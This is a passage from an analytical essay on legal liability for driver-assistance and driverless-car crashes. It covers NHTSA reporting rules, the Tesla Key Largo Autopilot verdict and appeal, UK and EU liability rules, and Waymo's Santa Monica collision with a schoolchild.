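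The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. The company must update a report the following month if it learns something materially new about certain items, including the written narrative. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

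Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version in force when Cruise's car hit the woman, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian, and had to file an update within ten days. A newer version changed the one-day deadline. NHTSA defends the change in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which ask for approval to continue collecting the reports for three more years. It says the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up, and that most companies also contact it directly after a serious crash. NHTSA estimates that the new version cuts the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

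The Cruise case gives this argument some support. Cruise contacted NHTSA within a day and filed its first written report on time, but the report was incomplete and the ten-day update repeated the omission, so stricter deadlines would not have helped. But the case also shows the danger of relying on companies to contact the agency, because NHTSA officials did not hear about the dragging at their first meeting with Cruise.

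Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, supports extending the order but objects to two of its features. The first is that companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. The agency still sees the full narrative, but researchers and the public may not, and that is where a company would explain that its car had moved after hitting someone. The group argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. Protecting trade secrets can justify withholding some technical data, but probably not the fact that a car dragged a pedestrian.

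The other objection is that the duty to report begins only when a company hears of a crash. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its driver assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month afterwards. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to find out about crashes whenever they have the technology to monitor their cars. This would matter most for driver assistance, because a robotaxi company already monitors its fleet.

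Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* also criticises the decision to stop collecting reports of driver assistance crashes when the only reporting trigger is that a vehicle was towed away. The loss to bystanders is indirect, because no pedestrian is hit in these crashes. But a fault that makes one car swerve into a wall may later make another swerve into a person, and NHTSA now has less chance of finding the fault before that happens.

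## Tesla in Key Largo: a driver who accepted the risk and two people who had not

Driver assistance also kills people outside the car. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Fortune (2025) reported that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of the Tahoe to look at the sky. The impact pushed the Tahoe into them, killing her and seriously injuring him.

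Angulo and the Benavides estate sued Tesla. According to Insurance Journal, their case produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system.

### What the driver and the company knew

The fullest account of the drive is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims a jury could hear. Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver and had to supervise it.

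Away from highways, Autopilot held the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode this by pressing the accelerator, which also stopped the cruise control from braking. The two sides disagreed about which other features stayed on. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning and did not brake. McGee admitted that if he had been watching, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which is about 11 seconds of driving at his speed.

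McGee had accepted the risk of using Autopilot in a fairly plain sense. He had to switch Autosteer on from the touchscreen while parked, and each time he used it he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. But he also believed the car would stop rather than hit a parked vehicle.

In the three months he owned the car, the driver had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his access.

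Nobody disputed before trial that McGee was better able than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. But over the previous three months, Tesla could have limited a feature that he kept misusing. Benavides and Angulo could do nothing at either stage because they did not know about him or his car.

### The claims about design and warnings

Judge Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' four claims. One alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that the car departed from its design. The other alleged that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, this claim failed because Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty that could support a claim based on reliance. The plaintiffs had never dealt with Tesla, so they could not sue over what it had told its customers.

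The remaining claims were that Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn about its dangers. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe.

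The plaintiffs proposed three alternatives, and Tesla (2025) answered each of them in a motion after the trial:

| Proposed design | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|
| Geofencing, which would stop Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only a hands-free Cadillac used geofencing |
| A camera to check that the driver is watching the road | Only four cars had one, and the usual method was to detect hands on the wheel |
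| Automatic braking and an alarm for obstacles outside the lane | In 2019 these systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and a wider setting would cause false alarms |

Geofencing is the plaintiffs' strongest example. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers use the feature on this two-lane country road. The car's 45 mph cap suggests that it could distinguish this road from a highway. Tesla replied that Cadillac's system depended on maps, while its own followed lane markings and could work in more places. Geofencing may therefore have made Autopilot less useful, but Tesla's reply doesn't explain why it left Autosteer available on roads where it had told owners not to use it.

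The comparison with other cars is also weaker than Tesla suggests. Under Florida law, jurors must consider the state of the art when the car was made, which includes scientific and technical knowledge as well as what most companies sold. Cadillac had shown that geofencing was possible. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had also recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and get better at detecting whether drivers were paying attention, but Tesla did not respond.

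McGee's crash shows why detecting hands on the wheel is not enough. By Tesla's account, the car sensed his hands for the 20 seconds before the crash, and during that time he was looking for his phone.

The argument about automatic braking is much weaker. Tesla tested top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and found that none could have avoided the collision. The plaintiffs' engineering expert acknowledged that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have come on. Tesla explained that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for future features but cannot steer or brake.

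This weakness could affect the whole verdict. Tesla argued in its motion that the court must order a new trial if any one of the plaintiffs' theories lacked sufficient evidence, because nobody could tell which theory the jury had relied on. This may be Tesla's best argument on liability, since it could succeed even if judges think the case for geofencing was sound.

In response to the claim about warnings, Tesla pointed out that speeding through a stop sign while looking at the floor is obviously dangerous. It added that the car had given McGee one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, and that he had never read the manual. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Bloom let the claim go ahead partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that drivers read on a touchscreen. That reason is not very persuasive for a driver who also ignored the warnings in front of him.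 The better criticism of Tesla is that it kept relying on warnings although it knew he ignored them.

### Whether the driver alone caused the crash

Tesla's main defense was that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and drivers also crash at that junction without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot there would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have dropped and reached for his phone in any car.

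The plaintiffs answered that McGee reached for it because he trusted the car. Their human-factors expert, Mary Cummings, thought he had expected the car to make up for his inattention, although she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. Tesla had also encouraged this trust. One of its videos stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a commentary from Marquette University Law School, notes that the footage was staged. There was no evidence that McGee had seen that video, but he said he had probably watched others, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel.

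In American law, an injury can have more than one cause. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but the judge still found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor". That seems right, because a system that does most of the steering and braking makes it easier for a driver to stop paying attention, so inattention is one of the dangers its maker has to design for. It is harder to show that a different design would have changed what McGee did, and the jury may have had that in mind when it put most of the blame on him.

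### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It assigned no fault to Benavides or Angulo. The compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victims' losses, worked out as follows:

| | Total losses | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
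| Total | $129 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Florida law, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla does not have to make up the difference if his settlement came to less than $86.4 million. Under this rule, bystanders who did nothing wrong bear the loss if the person most at fault cannot pay. In 2019, Florida did not require most car owners to carry insurance for injuries to other people.

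The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, for Benavides's estate and Angulo to share. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. To win these damages, the plaintiffs had to show by clear and convincing evidence that Tesla was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which Florida's courts compare to manslaughter. Before the trial, Judge Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximize profit.

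In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, supports the company. It argues that the verdict makes manufacturers insurers against every misuse of their products, and that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. Companies that draw that lesson may leave out features that would have saved lives.

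After the trial, the plaintiffs' lead counsel, Brett Schreiber, said the verdict reflected both McGee's negligence and the role of Autopilot and Tesla's claims about it, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Asks Judge to Overturn $243m Autopilot Verdict*. Another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Adam Boumel, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the road before it was safe.

The Chamber's argument is more convincing for emergency braking, which acts when a driver has already failed, than for a system that lets the driver do less. A company can also respond to the verdict by keeping driver assistance but restricting it to suitable roads and locking out drivers who repeatedly misuse it. Those measures lose Tesla some customers' goodwill, but without them the system endangers people outside the car.

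The appeal against the punitive damages looks stronger. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that the same reasoning applies here. It adds that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no fault, while punitive damages require extreme fault.

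But the man who died in *Banner* was the Tesla's driver. Warnings to drivers are good evidence that a company cared about people who could read them, but weaker evidence that it cared about people like Benavides, especially if the company could see that a driver was ignoring the warnings. The plaintiffs can use this difference to distinguish *Banner*, although much of that decision rests on industry standards, which were the same in both cases.

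The two sides also dispute how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber says she should have used only Tesla's share, for a limit of $127.7 million. Otherwise, it argues, a company that was 1 per cent at fault for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a smoking case in which the Florida Supreme Court applied the cap to the reduced compensatory award. However, that award was reduced because the smoker was partly at fault, and Benavides and Angulo were not at fault.

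The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to about the same amount as Tesla's compensatory share. The possible outcomes, apart from a new trial, are far apart:

| Decision | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold everything | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap at three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
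| Remove punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |
| Find Tesla not liable | None | None |

The attorneys general of the three states in the circuit also filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

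### Why a bystander can sue the maker

Benavides and Angulo could bring a strict liability claim because of decisions like *Elmore v. American Motors*, the 1969 case about the Rambler with the loose drive shaft. Four years earlier, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, had left open whether strict liability protected bystanders, because no known case had applied it to anyone but a user or consumer. Courts in Michigan and Connecticut then applied it to bystanders, and the California Supreme Court followed them in *Elmore*.

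Courts had already refused to let a manufacturer use its contract with a buyer to escape strict liability, so the court reasoned that a bystander's lack of a contract could not matter either. The manufacturer also did not need to have promised her that the product was safe. Strict liability was meant to make companies that sell defective products bear the cost of injuries, rather than people who are "powerless to protect themselves". The court extended the rule to retailers partly because a retailer may be the only business in the chain that an injured person can reach.

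Florida adopted strict liability in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), a case about a pedestrian hit by a reversing road grader, and the rule covered foreseeable bystanders from the start. Tesla cites *West* in its motion for the principle that a manufacturer need not make its products foolproof. The two principles are compatible because a bystander who sues must still prove a defect.

If a car's drive shaft falls off, a jury can tell that the car is defective without considering an alternative design. But Autopilot may have worked exactly as Tesla intended, so the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla should have designed it differently. Although lawyers call this strict liability, under the risk-utility test the jury comes close to deciding whether the company made a reasonable choice.

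The consumer-expectation test has a different problem. Tesla argued that ordinary consumers would not have expected a 2019 car to stop for an obstacle outside its lane while the driver pressed the accelerator. A buyer might well learn from the manual that the car would not stop. If the test considers only buyers, a company could lower the standard of safety for everyone by telling its customers to expect less. Courts should therefore also ask what people outside the car could reasonably expect, even though in 2019 they could not have expected much from automatic braking either.

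### Warnings, contracts and assumption of risk

Suppose that McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla. The company could have pointed to the messages that he accepted and the manual that he ignored. If his purchase contract sent disputes to private arbitration, he might have had to go there instead of to a jury. Tesla could also have argued assumption of risk, a defense against someone who knew about a particular danger and voluntarily faced it. (Florida courts now mostly treat such behavior as a form of carelessness that reduces the award, unless the person expressly agreed to the risk.)

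None of this works against Benavides or Angulo, who had agreed to nothing. Standing near a road, knowing that cars sometimes crash, is not agreeing to a defect in one of them. A company could argue otherwise, but by the same reasoning no pedestrian could ever sue a careless driver.

Contracts can still decide who ends up paying. A robotaxi company and its software supplier might agree that the supplier covers all claims. That agreement binds the two companies, but it doesn't stop an injured pedestrian from suing either one if the law makes it liable.

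A bystander can lose a claim about inadequate warnings because a stranger did not read them. Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning did not cause an injury if the person who should have read it never did. Tesla used this rule against the plaintiffs because McGee had not read the manual.

### When a bystander is careless

In *Elmore*, the court spoke of people injured "without any fault of their own". A careless bystander can still sue in most of the United States, but she usually recovers less. Under *West*, her failure to take ordinary care for her own safety can be a defense, but her failure to discover the defect or guard against the possibility of one is not, since she has no duty to inspect other people's machines.

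For example, a pedestrian who looks at her phone as she steps into the road might be 30 per cent at fault for an injury that costs her $1 million. She would recover up to $700,000. If she were 60 per cent at fault, she could recover $400,000 in California but nothing in Florida. Since 2023, Florida has barred claims by people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. A man who jumps in front of a robotaxi to see whether it will brake might recover nothing in either state. He knows about the danger and chooses it, so assumption of risk fits him much better than it fits Benavides.

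People sometimes have good reason to be in the road. In 2023 Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver assistance system that the driver must still supervise, hit and killed her. American courts generally do not blame someone for taking a reasonable risk to protect others, so Tesla could not have assumed that a jury would blame her for being in the road.

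Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms before a jury heard it (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The settlement may have been a good result for her, but other road users learned nothing from it about whether the system was defective. NHTSA is still investigating whether the system fails to detect when glare, dust or fog has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns drivers in time.

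### Britain: the insurer pays first

The Key Largo plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict, largely because they had to prove what was wrong with the car. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, anyone injured in an accident caused by a car driving itself does not have to prove that someone was careless or that the software had a defect. The car's insurer must compensate them, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Parliament kept this rule in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which also sets the standard of driving that these cars must meet.

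The victim must still prove three things:

- The car was one that the law recognises as automated, and it was driving itself at the time.
- It caused the accident, at least in part.
- She suffered injury or other loss as a result.

The Act does not define what it means for a car to cause an accident. If a cyclist runs a red light and hits a robotaxi that is driving perfectly, the insurer could argue that the cyclist alone caused the accident. But in Cruise's San Francisco collision, the woman could have claimed for the dragging without finding out why the software moved the car. The insurer can pay victims less if their own carelessness contributed, as in an ordinary road accident.

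The Act also protects bystanders more than the insured. If an owner fails to install a safety-critical update, the policy may exclude the owner's own injuries but not a pedestrian's. The insurer has to pay the pedestrian and can then seek the money from the owner.

This rule would not have covered the Key Largo crash, because McGee had to supervise Autopilot. In Britain, Benavides's family and Angulo would instead have claimed from McGee's ordinary motor insurer. They would have needed to prove that he drove carelessly, which he admitted. British motorists must carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people, so the family and Angulo could have received full compensation without proving anything about Tesla.

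The main weakness of paying victims first is that it may do little to make cars safer. Once the insurer has paid the victim, it has to decide whether an expensive claim against the manufacturer is worthwhile. If not, it recovers the payout through car owners' premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the fault. Large insurers are still better placed than most injured pedestrians to bring such a claim, since they can hire experts and spot the same failure in many accidents.

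### The European Union: easier proof against the maker

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, keeps the claim against the manufacturer but makes it easier to prove. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, so cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, whether sold inside a machine or separately. It protects any injured person, including someone hit by a delivery robot, and a company cannot limit its liability to that person by contract.

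A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's introductory text refers to the expectations of the public at large and states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This would have helped Benavides's family, because whether the car was defective would not depend on what Tesla had told its customers.

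The injured person still has to prove the defect, her loss, and the causal link between them. Once she has presented a plausible claim, though, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

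The disclosure rule could have mattered in Key Largo. Electrek reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, that an independent researcher then recovered it, and that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had argued in August that the data was never lost and that the judge had already found no bad faith. Under the directive, a victim might not need a researcher to recover the data, because the company's failure to produce it would count against the company.

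The presumption about obvious malfunctions would have helped less, because Autopilot may have done what Tesla designed it to do. The plaintiffs would still have had to persuade a court that the public was entitled to a safer design. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, so someone hit by an old robot could have no claim under the directive.

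The directive's treatment of shared fault differs sharply from Florida's:

| | Florida product claim | British insurer-first rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The maker, for its own share of fault | The car's insurer, in full | The maker, in full |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | Yes | No | Yes, with the help of presumptions |
| If another driver was also at fault | The maker pays less | The insurer pays, then seeks a contribution | The maker pays, then seeks a contribution |
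| If the victim was careless | She recovers less, or nothing if more than half to blame | She recovers less | She may recover less or nothing |
| Punitive damages | In extreme cases | No | The directive provides none |

On the Florida jury's figures, the directive would have made Tesla liable to the victims for the full $129 million, and Tesla would then have had to recover McGee's share from him. European courts usually value injuries much lower, so the sum would probably have been smaller. But Tesla, rather than Angulo and Benavides's family, would have borne the risk that McGee could not pay.

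## Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026: how careful a driverless car must be near children

The driver in Key Largo admitted that he had been careless. It is much harder to say whether a Waymo robotaxi was driving carelessly on 23 January 2026, when it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo, a sister company of Google, argued that its car did better than an attentive human would have. Critics replied that a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

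### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am the robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north on 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the robotaxi, went round the front and ran into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

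The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car was well under the 25 mph limit but 2 mph over the school zone's. Nothing published shows that it broke the lower limit, since it could have left the zone at 15 mph and then accelerated gently.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, one of which hid the girl. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes the vehicles as queued at a stop sign rather than double-parked. In either case, a driver should realize that children may be getting out of cars.

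NHTSA also planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it follows posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. According to Waymo's reply, the agency asked the company to explain how it maps school zones and determines the speed limit in each. Neither agency has announced a conclusion, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

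### Reaction and caution

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car would then have had more than five times as much kinetic energy when it hit her.

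The model is apparently what Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* and are frank about what it leaves out.

They divide safe driving into two stages. Conflict avoidance means preventing dangerous situations, for example by keeping a safe distance or allowing for what a parked vehicle might hide. Collision avoidance means braking hard or swerving after somebody does something surprising. NIEON covers only the second stage, so until the moment of surprise, the modelled human drives exactly as the Waymo did, at the same speed.

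Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software prevented 12 of the collisions and the modelled human prevented 10, which is useful evidence that the software reacts well. But in Santa Monica the modelled human passed a line of stopped cars outside a school at 17 mph only because the robotaxi had, so the 14 mph figure cannot show whether that speed was sensible.

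Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, would compare the Waymo robotaxi with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to visible risks before anyone runs out. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that drivers should expect a child to step out between cars at school drop-off, because this is ordinary there. He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit a car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who sees somebody sitting in a parked car may slow down or move over in case the door opens.

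Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Koopman also suggested a careful driver might have taken another route. This is less convincing for a car that a passenger had just sent to the school, but once the car was empty, it could have waited a few minutes or crept past the queue without making anybody late. Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

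The transport researcher William Riggs defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He pointed out that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. He is probably right about how people drive, but drivers who speed past a school are a poor standard for what a company owes the children outside it.

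Waymo has since announced a model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, that might address Koopman's point better. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" human driver that can also represent how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids them early. If ReD were used to set the speed on 24th Street, the result would bear directly on NHTSA's question.

The published tests do not yet go that far. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) tested the underlying model on three kinds of conflict: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that drifts across the road, and a car that turns into the driver's path. None involved a pedestrian. The model also assumes that other road users will probably follow the rules until one of them breaks a rule. This is a realistic account of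 how adults treat other drivers, but it is not safe to assume that nine-year-olds outside a school will follow the rules.

A deeper problem with using such a model as a standard is that it can describe human driving well without showing how people ought to drive, which is what a court or regulator wants to know. Schumann and colleagues judged the model by how closely it matched people in driving simulators, including their failures. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most of the people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs.

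### What a slightly lower speed would have changed

The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to about 6 mph before it hit her. If it had braked just as hard from the same point but started at about 15.9 mph, it would have stopped just as it reached her. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The square of the robotaxi's speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253 before the impact, and √253 is about 15.9.

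| Speed when braking began | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit at that spot) | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph (the actual speed) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 15.9 mph | 0 |
| 15 mph (the limit 40 feet earlier) | Stops about a foot short |

(The last row assumes braking at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. The robotaxi would then have braked for only about 3.2 metres.)

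So a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would have stopped in time, assuming it braked equally hard from the same spot. The calculation also uses an impact speed of exactly 6 mph, although Waymo says it was lower, and leaves out the shorter distance that a slower car covers before its brakes take effect. Correcting either would raise the threshold a little above 15.9 mph.

The table makes a shakier assumption about the girl, that she runs the same path and comes out when the car is at the same distance. A car that had driven more slowly along the street would have been further back when she ran out. Driving 30 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes half a second longer, in which a running child covers about the width of a car. She came from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car might have missed her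 without braking, but a much faster one might have gone by before she ran out. Nobody can choose a safe speed by relying on such luck, so stopping distance is the better guide.

By the same method, Waymo's braking about a quarter of a second sooner than a human would account for the difference between hitting her at 6 mph and at 14 mph, assuming both braked at 0.8 g. An attentive human who reacted that much later than the robotaxi would have had to approach at roughly 12 to 14 mph to stop in time, depending on how quickly the robotaxi itself reacted.

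Waymo could therefore argue that its cars may safely go a little faster than a careful human. If 12 mph is the right speed for a person passing the queue, a robotaxi could pass it at nearly 16 mph and still stop for the same child. But then the faster reactions would benefit only the company and its passengers, who would save a second or two. The children on the pavement could fairly ask the company to match the careful driver's speed and give them the extra safety margin.

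This shows that the collision was physically avoidable, but not that Waymo was at fault. Some lower speed would prevent almost any collision, and nobody could have known the figure of 15.9 mph beforehand. If the girl had run out one metre closer to the car, the figure would have been about 13 mph. Fault depends on the speed a reasonable driver would have chosen before she appeared.

The critics have a fairly strong case on that question. The danger was easy to foresee, and slowing down would have delayed the car very little. Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes nine seconds longer, and the robotaxi had no passenger. The video could weaken the case, for example by showing that the car had a clear view along the queue, or strengthen it by showing that other children were visibly climbing out of cars. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA and the plaintiffs' expert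 in the Key Largo trial, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo's cars have a very good safety record overall. According to the company's data, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (0.67 per million miles, against an estimated 3.77) and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt.

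The results for people outside cars are at least as good:

| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven. Chance could not explain a gap this wide, even with so few crashes. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction for pedestrians is probably between about 85 and 97 per cent.

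To make that estimate, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage figures for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses. It leaves out freeways, which California closed to its driverless cars in November 2026. It then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

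Most of the result does not depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes, which is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and it makes no such adjustment for those.

The choice of human drivers for comparison is more open to criticism. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn against comparing a new car full of safety equipment with an average human driver, who may be drunk or distracted and whose car may be 12 years old, because some of the software's apparent benefit could come from better brakes. Waymo responds with a study, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims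 were 90 per cent lower than for human-driven cars of recent model years. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Waymo acknowledges it cannot yet compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Quartz (2026) reports two further limits raised by analysts. Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Koopman and Widen cite an American rate of one death for every 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to support a claim about deaths alone.

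Koopman and Widen add that thousands of cars with the same software can all fail in the same way. A bad update could injure many people in one day, and no one could have predicted it from the earlier record. This is a good reason for caution about future versions, but the past figures are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than ordinary drivers would have on the same streets.

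### What an average can and cannot settle

Courts decide whether a driver was careless in a particular crash, and a clean history affects the punishment at most. As Koopman and Widen write, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." Similarly, having the lowest death rate in the hospital does not excuse a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, although that one mistake does not prove that the hospital would be better off without her.

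The second point is in Waymo's favor. Even if its car drove carelessly on 24th Street, the company has had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. A city that banned Waymo's cars because of this crash could expect more injured pedestrians, unless people stopped making the trips they now take in those cars.

The average can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. Koopman and Widen imagine a case in which automated cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Waymo's cars have not injured anyone in this way, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. By November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases that school year, according to KQED.

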